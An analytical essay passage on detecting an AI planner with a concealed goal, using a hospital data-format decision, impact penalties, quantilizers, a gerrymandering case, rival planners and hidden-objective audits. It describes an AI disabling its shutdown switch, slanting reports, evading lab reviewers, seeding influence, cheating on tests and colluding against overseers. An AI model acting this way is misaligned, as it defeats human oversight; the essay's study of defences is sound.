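Seeds are hard for this check to catch because their effects come late. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it immediately looks almost harmless, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it at the next step. With the discount factor used in their experiments (γ = 0.996), the penalty is 1 if the comparison looks one step ahead, but 1/(1 − γ) = 250 if the agent is compared with one that has been switched off. Turner and colleagues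 suggest simulating several steps ahead. To judge a set of worked examples this way, the board would have to simulate years of copying by contractors it doesn't know.

The board also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. On AXRP, Turner described a world shaped like a branching tree, where every move closes off some options and the agent cannot stay where it is. He expects methods like his to have a lot of trouble when an agent must make irreversible choices quickly and the right one depends on what people really want. If the hospitals' old systems are close to failing, the authority is in a similar position and has no harmless default to use as a baseline.

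### A reversibility requirement

Suppose instead that the board accepts only plans it can undo. Relative reachability, a measure by Krakovna and others, formalises a similar idea by penalising an agent for making other situations harder to reach. Turner and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own penalty. The hospitals would need only a simple rule that, for the next ten years, the authority must be able to move to another format for no more than £3 million.

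This rule limits how much damage a biased choice can do. If Format A turned out to cost £10 million more than Format B, the authority could pay £3 million to switch. But both formats can satisfy the rule, so the planner can still choose between them. If Format A costs only £2 million more, switching would cost more than it saved. The planner can therefore cost the authority up to £3 million without giving it a reason to switch. Even when switching would save money, the authority will only know that if somebody works out how Format B would have performed.

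Most seeds would easily pass the check. The authority can delete the worked examples from its own manual in an afternoon, but not the copies that contractors have taken to other regions. A rule that covered those copies would have to forbid the authority from sharing its work.

Some honest plans can't pass because they require steps that can't be undone. Privacy law might require the hospitals to destroy old records after conversion, and a vaccination campaign or a bridge demolition can't be reversed. The board would need exceptions for steps the task requires, and the planner would be the one explaining why the task requires them.

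### A ban on misleading the approver

The planner's explanations suggest another rule, which is to reject any deliverable that leaves the board with a false belief relevant to its decision. An independent evaluator could question board members after they read the report and compare their answers with the facts. This would catch true but misleading statements, which a check for false sentences would miss. For example, it is true that no hospital using Format A has lost records in a network failure, but a member who took this as evidence of reliability would give a wrong answer about how often the format had been tested.

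The evaluator can compare answers only with facts it has, so the ban can't make up for a trial that nobody ran. The ban also doesn't affect a biased choice that the planner reports accurately.

One could extend the rule to cover beliefs about the planner's motives. The board probably assumes, wrongly, that its planner has no further aim, so the rule would then forbid every concealed goal by definition. But the evaluator couldn't apply it without knowing what the planner wanted, which was the original problem.

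Some alignment researchers hope to train AI systems not to think deceptively in the first place. One objection is that an AI could deceive people without any single step being recognisably deceptive. In a deliberately far-fetched story from the debate, an AI sends experiments to a biology laboratory. Training has taught it to drop any thought about getting round its human reviewers. It notices that long, unfamiliar instructions lead to delays, but it can't think about the reason, which is that people are reading them. So it treats the delays as an ordinary scheduling problem. It translates the situation into an abstract network, as it does with many other problems, and searches for the fastest route, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. This gets the long instructions past review, although each step in its reasoning was a generally useful way of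 solving problems and none looked like a plan to deceive anyone.

The hospital planner could reach a slanted report by a similar route. It might notice that boards are quicker to approve reports with fewer open questions, cut the open questions to save the reader's time, and order the remaining facts by their relevance to the recommended design. An editor might do each of these things. The argument shows that a list of forbidden steps is a weak defence when the result would serve the planner's goal and the planner is good at finding ways to get results. It doesn't show that honest AI is impossible, and it allows that people who understood a system's thinking well enough could prevent such slanting.

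Strict enforcement would also catch honest planners. Any ten-page summary of a plan several hundred pages long will give some reader a wrong idea, so the evaluator would have to decide which misunderstandings matter.

The table sets the wider checks beside the original one.

| Check | Biased choices | Selective framing | Seeding | Honest plans it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent behaviour | Misses them | Misses it | Catches seeds that keep influence for the AI | Few, mainly plans that need an AI component |
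| Penalty on changed abilities | Catches them only if the favoured option changes more | Misses it | Catches effects within the simulated period | Many ambitious plans |
| Reversibility | Limits the loss to about the cost of switching | Misses it | Catches lock-in at the authority but not copies elsewhere | Plans with necessary permanent steps |
| Ban on misleading | Misses them if the report is accurate | Catches false impressions but not missing trials | Misses it | Reports that simplify |

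Using all four checks together would leave the planner fewer plans to choose from. But the three-step argument also applies to the combination, so the hospital planner could still submit a reversible Format A design with a fair report.

### If every accepted plan is good enough

The strength of these checks may matter less than it seems, because the board doesn't need to know who is steering if it can refuse every plan that isn't good enough. Suppose the best possible design would be worth £50 million to the authority, and the board accepts only designs worth at least £45 million. Even if the planner hunts for the worst design that will pass, the authority loses at most £5 million. If V(p) is the worth of the accepted plan, V\* is the worth of the best one and t is the threshold, then

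V\* − V(p) ≤ V\* − t.

This holds for every goal the planner might have, including harming the authority. It doesn't depend on any theory of which goals AI systems tend to have, and the board doesn't have to detect anything.

The bound also makes the indistinguishability argument much weaker. The planner escapes detection because an honest planner might have written the same plan, but then the board would have been content with this plan from an honest planner, and the hospitals will run equally well whoever wrote it. Human contractors also have habits and favourite suppliers, and clients manage these with specifications and acceptance tests. It is also fair to compare the plan with the best design from a human firm, not just with the best possible plan. If the firm's design would have been worth £40 million, the authority gains at least £5 million from using the planner, honest or not. A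 board that still finds the possible loss too large can raise the threshold, although it will then reject more honest plans.

This reply seems right for a single plan whose worth the board can measure. The first difficulty is that the board estimates V(p) rather than observing it, partly from the planner's report, and the threshold applies only to what the estimate includes. Suppose a design scores £46 million on everything the board measures but costs £8 million in nurses' time, which nobody measured. The design is worth £38 million, and the authority has lost £12 million against the best design instead of the promised £5 million.

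Honest planners make such mistakes too. A planner that only wants to spread Format A has no particular reason to waste nurses' time, so its unmeasured effects may be no worse than an honest planner's. The danger is greater when the concealed goal conflicts with something the board cares about but can't measure, because the planner gains by choosing the plans that do the most harm to what the board can't measure. The authority's estimate is also unlikely to include harm to anyone else. A hundred boards could each accept a good design and together decide the format for regions that would have preferred the other one.

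Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, show how far a guarantee can go when somebody does observe the losses. They adapt the penalty from attainable utility preservation, but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of weaker overseers, and adjust its strength λ after each decision:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the loss observed after decision t, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a bad result and less cautious after a good one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as enough caution would prevent the losses. In their tests on software tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, adversarially misaligned agent, and the violation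 rate was close to the target.

The guarantee covers only observed losses. When ℓₜ is 0, λ falls by ηα. A planner that steers without causing any visible loss would therefore make the system less cautious with every plan, until a visible loss pushed λ up again.

The other difficulty is that small losses can compound. If each plan delivers 98 per cent of what the best plan would have, fifty successive plans deliver only about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰), even though each might have met a reasonable standard. This assumes that each plan builds on the result of the one before, as when a planner helps to design the next planner or when this year's savings pay for next year's project. If fifty unrelated plans each lose 2 per cent, the total loss is also 2 per cent. Hospital records systems in fifty separate regions are probably closer to this second case.

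Where losses do compound, whether the board detects them depends on its baseline. All fifty plans would pass a rule that each must be worth at least 95 per cent of the best plan available at the time, because the best available plan gets worse as earlier losses accumulate. The sixth plan would break a rule that results must stay within 10 per cent of what was achievable at the start, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.904 and 0.98⁶ is about 0.886. But to apply this second rule, the board would have to estimate what a long series of best plans would have achieved, when nobody will have carried out that series. The board also couldn't tell the cause from a shortfall, because honest planners who fell 1 per cent short each time would leave about 61 per cent of what was achievable after fifty plans.

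## Checks that compare plans or limit the planner's choice

The hospital planner passes any fair check on its finished plan because an honest planner could have written the same plan. But an honest planner might write it less often, and a board can look for that difference by comparing many choices. The board can also take some choices away from the planner or investigate the planner itself.

### The Pennsylvania electoral map

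Baseline planners are comparable planners without the suspected goal, so their choices show what is normal for the same brief. VIBench's control models served this purpose. American courts have taken this kind of comparison further with electoral maps, because a map can have equal, connected districts and still be drawn to favour one party.

In *League of Women Voters of PA v. Pennsylvania*, decided in 2018, voters challenged the congressional map the state legislature adopted in 2011. Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats in each of the next three elections, including 2012, when Democrats received 50.8 per cent of the vote. The trial court refused to make legislators disclose their intentions, so much of the case depended on what experts could infer from the map.

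Jowei Chen, a political scientist, had a computer draw 500 maps using traditional rules. Districts had to be connected, compact and equal in population, and they could split counties and towns only when necessary. He then used past statewide elections to work out which party each district favoured. The legislature's map had 13 Republican districts, and none of the simulated maps had more than 10.

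Chen also tested some innocent explanations. The legislature might have wanted to protect sitting members of both parties, so he drew another 500 maps that protected 17 of them. Again, none had more than 10 Republican districts. A hospital board could test its planner's explanation in the same way. If the planner says it chose Format A because of the conversion tools, the board can tell the baseline planners to give those tools the same weight and see whether they choose Format A too.

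The mathematician Wesley Pegden started from the legislature's map and had a computer make about a trillion small random changes to it. Of the resulting maps, 99.999999 per cent were less biased than the original, which suggests that somebody had carefully tuned the map for bias. The percentage isn't the probability that a neutral mapmaker would have avoided the legislature's map, because maps a few changes apart closely resemble one another.

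Wendy Cho, an expert for the legislators, argued that Chen's program didn't sample maps properly at random, that 500 maps were too few and that both Chen and Pegden had left out legitimate considerations. She had not examined the algorithms, and the trial court rejected her criticisms of them. It agreed that Pegden had ignored town boundaries and the protection of incumbents, and it noted that Chen had not considered communities of interest, meaning places whose residents have reasons to share a representative.

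The objection about sample size is partly right. Even if none of 500 independent maps has 13 Republican districts, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/500)) at 95 per cent confidence, so the count alone doesn't support Chen's claim of "well-over 99.9 percent statistical certainty". His conclusion is still convincing because the simulated maps fell three seats short of 13.

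The two sides also disagreed about how to measure bias. According to the Public Interest Law Center, which represented the voters, the legislators' expert Nolan McCarty calculated that Republicans would most likely win 9 or 10 seats under the real map and 11 under Chen's simulated ones, so by his measure the real map did not favour Republicans. The court preferred Chen's measure, which had correctly predicted all 54 congressional elections held under the real map.

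The trial court accepted that the map was an outlier but still rejected the voters' claims, partly because nobody had given it a standard for how much partisan advantage is too much. The state's Supreme Court then struck the map down. A board that finds its planner leans towards Format A would also have to decide how much of a lean is acceptable, because a comparison can only measure the lean.

The legislature also steered the outcome fairly carelessly. Its map split 28 counties, while none of Chen's first 500 simulated maps split more than 16. A mapmaker who had settled for ten Republican districts and split fewer counties could have stayed within the simulated range, as the hospital planner does.

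### How many plans a comparison needs

Suppose baseline planners choose Format A half the time. The board wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a planner that chooses it more often, and it must also decide how often it will tolerate accusing an honest planner. The approximate number of plans it needs is:

| How often the planner chooses Format A | Plans needed if 1 honest planner in 20 may be accused | Plans needed if 1 in 1,000 may be accused |
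|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 21 |
| 75% | 23 | 60 |
| 60% | 150 | 380 |
| 55% | 620 | 1,540 |

Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of plans needed to detect it. A board can run an AI planner on the same brief hundreds of times and have simple software count the formats, whereas Pennsylvania draws a new congressional map only about once a decade. So even the number of plans in the last row may be practical, provided the planner chooses in these trial runs as it would in real ones.

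The table also assumes that the board knows the normal rate exactly. VIBench's unaffiliated models differed by as much as 24 percentage points in how often they used Google's services, and extra plans from the suspected planner can't remove that uncertainty about the normal rate. The baseline planners might even share the concealed goal. If they all learnt from designs full of Format A examples, the hospital planner would look normal.

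A board that knows what to look for can detect a tilt from fewer plans. In the earlier calculation with six open decisions, a planner that gave up 5 per cent of merit gained about 1.9 for its goal in each plan, while the natural spread between plans was 2.45. If the board could score every option by how much it helped Format A, it would need about ten plans to detect the tilt at the looser standard. Chen's seat count also added up many small choices, and everyone already knew which party to count for.

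One unusual plan provides no such sample. A computer can draw a thousand lawful maps because the rules fit into a program, but nobody can write a program that produces a thousand workable plans for reversing ageing. If only one planner can write such a plan, there are no baseline planners to compare it with. Running it again would show whether it makes the same choices each time, but consistency wouldn't reveal a concealed goal, because a planner that always picks the best design is also consistent. The approver can't rely on searching the plan for oddities either, because a plan with 1,000 independent features will have, on average, one that occurs by chance in only one plan in 1,000.

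### Letting a lottery make the final choice

If the board can't tell why the planner prefers one acceptable plan, it can stop the planner from choosing. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a method in *Quantilizers* (2016), which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) had summarised before publication. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution, such as the plans that competent people would write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. It ranks these plans by expected value and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

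This limits how much the method can favour any plan. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the proof. If D(a) is the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying each plan's probability by its cost c(a), which must not be negative, and adding up gives

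expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

If q = 0.01, the lottery picks from the best 1 per cent of plans. Suppose one trusted plan in 100,000 contains a hidden flaw that would cost the authority £10 million. The expected cost of using a random trusted plan is then £100, and the expected cost of using the quantilizer is at most 100 times that, or £10,000. The quantilizer has a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 of picking a flawed plan. A system that took the highest-ranked plan might pick a flawed one every time if the flaw raised the score.

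The bound doesn't protect the authority if the planner supplies the distribution. Suppose the planner writes 10,000 candidate plans, puts the flaw in 100 of them, and makes those 100 score highest. The expected cost of a random candidate is now £100,000, and 100 times that is £10 million. The inequality still holds, but the lottery picks a flawed plan every time. With Format A, the planner needn't hide anything, because it can use that format in every candidate.

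The planner mustn't supply the scores either. If half of the trusted plans use Format A, a planner that controls the ranking can fill the top 1 per cent with them. The factor of 100 strongly limits how often rare features can appear in the top 1 per cent, but it doesn't limit common ones. The lottery removes the planner's influence over the format only when somebody else provides both the plans and the scores.

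Carey identifies another assumption, that the trusted plans adequately meet the requirements nobody wrote down. They might do so only on average, if most have unstated virtues that make up for a few disasters. A quantilizer could then select the disasters. If the unstated virtues can be arbitrarily large, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only copying the trusted distribution is safe in this sense.

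Carey also tried the method on three simple control tasks and games, each with a misleading or incomplete score. Quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the score, all of which exploited it. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in a task where a simulated robot had to hop, clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human players. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments support using quantilization to avoid exploiting a bad score, but give little evidence that it improves on the people it learns from.

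MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that a quantilizer can make a harmful plan up to 1/q times as likely in each round, and these factors multiply across rounds. Suppose a seed works only if three successive regional plans each contain one piece of it, and each piece appears in one trusted plan in 1,000. Three random trusted plans would contain the whole seed one time in a billion, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to one time in 1,000.

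The main drawback is reduced capability. People can't supply a trusted distribution of plans they couldn't devise, and a quantilizer can't choose a plan outside the distribution. A model trained to imitate people could supply more candidates, but the board would then have to trust that model. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. A rougher version, which needs no special training, is for the board to take the best of 100 independent trusted plans. It is then at most 100 times as likely to use any given plan as if it had picked one at random.

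A coin toss may be enough for a single decision. If engineers who don't report to the planner think the formats are equally good, the board can ask for a design in each and toss a coin. The planner could respond by making the Format B design barely adequate, so somebody would still have to check that the two designs are similar in quality.

### Briefs that leave less open

The board can also settle choices before the planner starts. Cryptographers face a similar problem when they choose constants for their algorithms. Many values might work equally well, so a designer who picks freely could pick ones with a weakness that only the designer knows about. Designers therefore often derive constants from a simple public rule, such as taking the digits of a well-known mathematical number. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the designer followed the rule.

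A designer who can choose among, say, 16 rules that all look natural still has four bits of choice, though a free choice of constants would give far more. For the hospital brief, the board should write the rule itself before it sees any designs, because a planner that proposed the rule could pick one that leads to Format A. The board's rule might be that the region will use whichever format serves the most patients in neighbouring regions.

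An honest planner would lose almost nothing under such rules if they covered details that have little effect on quality. For example, the brief could require field names from a public list and worked examples that use the two formats equally often, which would remove some seeds. Drexler notes that prompts for planning models can include budget constraints and sketches or precedents, which would also narrow the range of plans.

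Settling important decisions by rule can lose more merit than it protects. In the earlier calculation, an honest planner with four options for each of six decisions achieved a total merit of about 6.2, and a planner that ignored merit could gain as much for its goal. If the brief settles three of the decisions without regard to merit, both totals fall to about 3.1. The authority then loses about ten times as much merit as it lost to the subtle planner, which gave up only 5 per cent, or about 0.3. Such a rule would make sense only if the authority also wanted to prevent the effects of the steering, such as the spread of one format.

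A rule based on merit avoids most of this loss, but to write one, the board needs expertise and has to know which decisions will matter. The board can't use the brief to settle a choice that none of its members know exists, and a very capable planner is likely to find such choices.

### Rival planners and separate explainers

Several planners working independently would give the board alternatives to compare. The hospital planner left out that two neighbouring regions are moving to Format B, but a rival planner that favours Format B has a reason to tell the board. The rival can also propose a trial that Format B is likely to win. Each rival's report may be slanted, but one can include facts that another omits.

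This works only if the rival planners have different leanings and have the relevant facts. Three planners trained on much the same material might all favour Format A without flagging it. The authority also has to pay for several complete plans and compare them. If the board chooses between two nearly equal designs, one planner will still have determined the format, though the board will at least know it had a choice.

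A separate explainer addresses selective framing more directly. The board would give another system the designs and test logs, without the planner's report or recommendation, and ask it to explain the options. The planner would no longer decide what goes in the summary and what goes on page 180. But the explainer can't report a trial that nobody ran, and it sees only the designs and notes the planner provides. It might also be biased. Having one explainer argue for the design and another argue against it would help with this bias but give the board more to read.

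### Whether the rivals would collude

All of this assumes that the systems won't cooperate against the board. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems with superhuman abilities, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument. His conditions include varied critics, any one of which might expose a deception. Designers would also allow only the communication a task needs, and give each system only the information relevant to its work. They would often apply a fixed model to each problem separately, so that it can't remember favours and return them.

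Adding critics helps more when they decide independently. If each of 20 independent critics has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a slanted report, the chance that at least one does so is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If all 20 are copies of one model and always make the same decision as each other, the chance is still 10 per cent. More critics also raise more false alarms. If each of 20 independent critics wrongly objects to 5 per cent of honest plans, 64 per cent of honest plans will face at least one objection.

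Critics say Drexler underestimates how well the systems could cooperate. If 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way to do so, whatever circumstances the designers have arranged and even if their goals differ. Suppose two AIs each want complete control of the future, which is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the other. If people stop them both, each gets 0. Both would therefore prefer to defeat the people and then toss a coin for control, which gives each an expected value of 1/2. Only exactly opposite goals would remove this shared interest, and developers don't know how to give AIs goals that precisely.

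Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not a general appeal to smart entities. Other defenders argued that a coalition between AIs would be temporary, and that an AI might gain as much by siding with people. One compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. People would stop using any system they caught deceiving them, so if a single system told the truth, all the others would lose. The critics answered that AIs may be able to predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate, while people can't predict the AIs and so can't join their agreement.

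Neither side has shown what very capable systems would do. The critics are right that competition doesn't guarantee honesty, but their argument assumes that the systems have lasting goals and can predict what the others will do. Drexler's conditions are meant to make that prediction difficult. One researcher who finds his case convincing thinks the approach requires careful design and many systems, and expects an unconstrained contest between only two very capable AIs to end in collusion. This reading seems sensible, and it suggests that a board should not rely on one planner and one critic.

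Rival planners can more easily agree to steer a plan's content than to take over the world. One planner's goal might concern only the data format, and another's only which supplier gets the contract. If neither comments on the other's preferred choice, both achieve their goals without risking an illegal or dangerous act.

Forgetting each plan prevents an evaluating system from returning a planner's earlier favour, but it also prevents the system from detecting that the planner has chosen Format A in 18 of its last 20 plans. People or simple counting software would need to track those choices.

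### Audits for hidden objectives

An auditor can look for the goal in the planner instead of in its plans. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes how they created the objective with an exploitable reward model, then judged auditing methods by how well each helped to diagnose it. Three of the teams found the objective. Skilled people can therefore sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but this evidence comes from one model and four teams.

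In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 56 models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a tendency to self-promote when summarising information. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

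The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. With only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool used another model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the audited model was more likely to reveal what it had learnt.

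The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the auditing tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learnt from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

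Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but they were less effective overall than the best prompting tools. Altering the models to make them more honest reduced success to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Some successes are relevant to the hospital case because the behaviour appeared only in a narrow setting. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation, but when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to teach the model the behaviour.

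In another case, a model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs through ordinary conversation and in up to 15 of 16 with the best tools. But this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used while developing the tools, so the tools may help less with an unfamiliar model.

The agent often found a relevant clue without guessing what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool showed internal activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. An auditor of the hospital planner could similarly see signs of an interest in medical data without guessing that the planner prefers Format A.

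Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training, and their main results concern a single base model. Their success rates therefore do not estimate how often an audit would find a real planner's concealed goal, and an audit that finds none is weak evidence that the planner has none. Auditing also requires access to the planner, and some tools require access to its internal activity, which a developer may refuse to give a hospital board.

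An audit that produces only a list of suspicions can still be useful, because the board can count how often each suspected choice appears in new plans. Suppose an auditor makes ten guesses, including that the planner favours Format A. If baseline planners choose each suspected option half the time, the board can test all ten guesses on about 60 new plans. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for each guess, the board would wrongly accuse an honest planner at most 1 per cent of the time. If the planner chose Format A in three plans out of four, the board would have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the guess about Format A.
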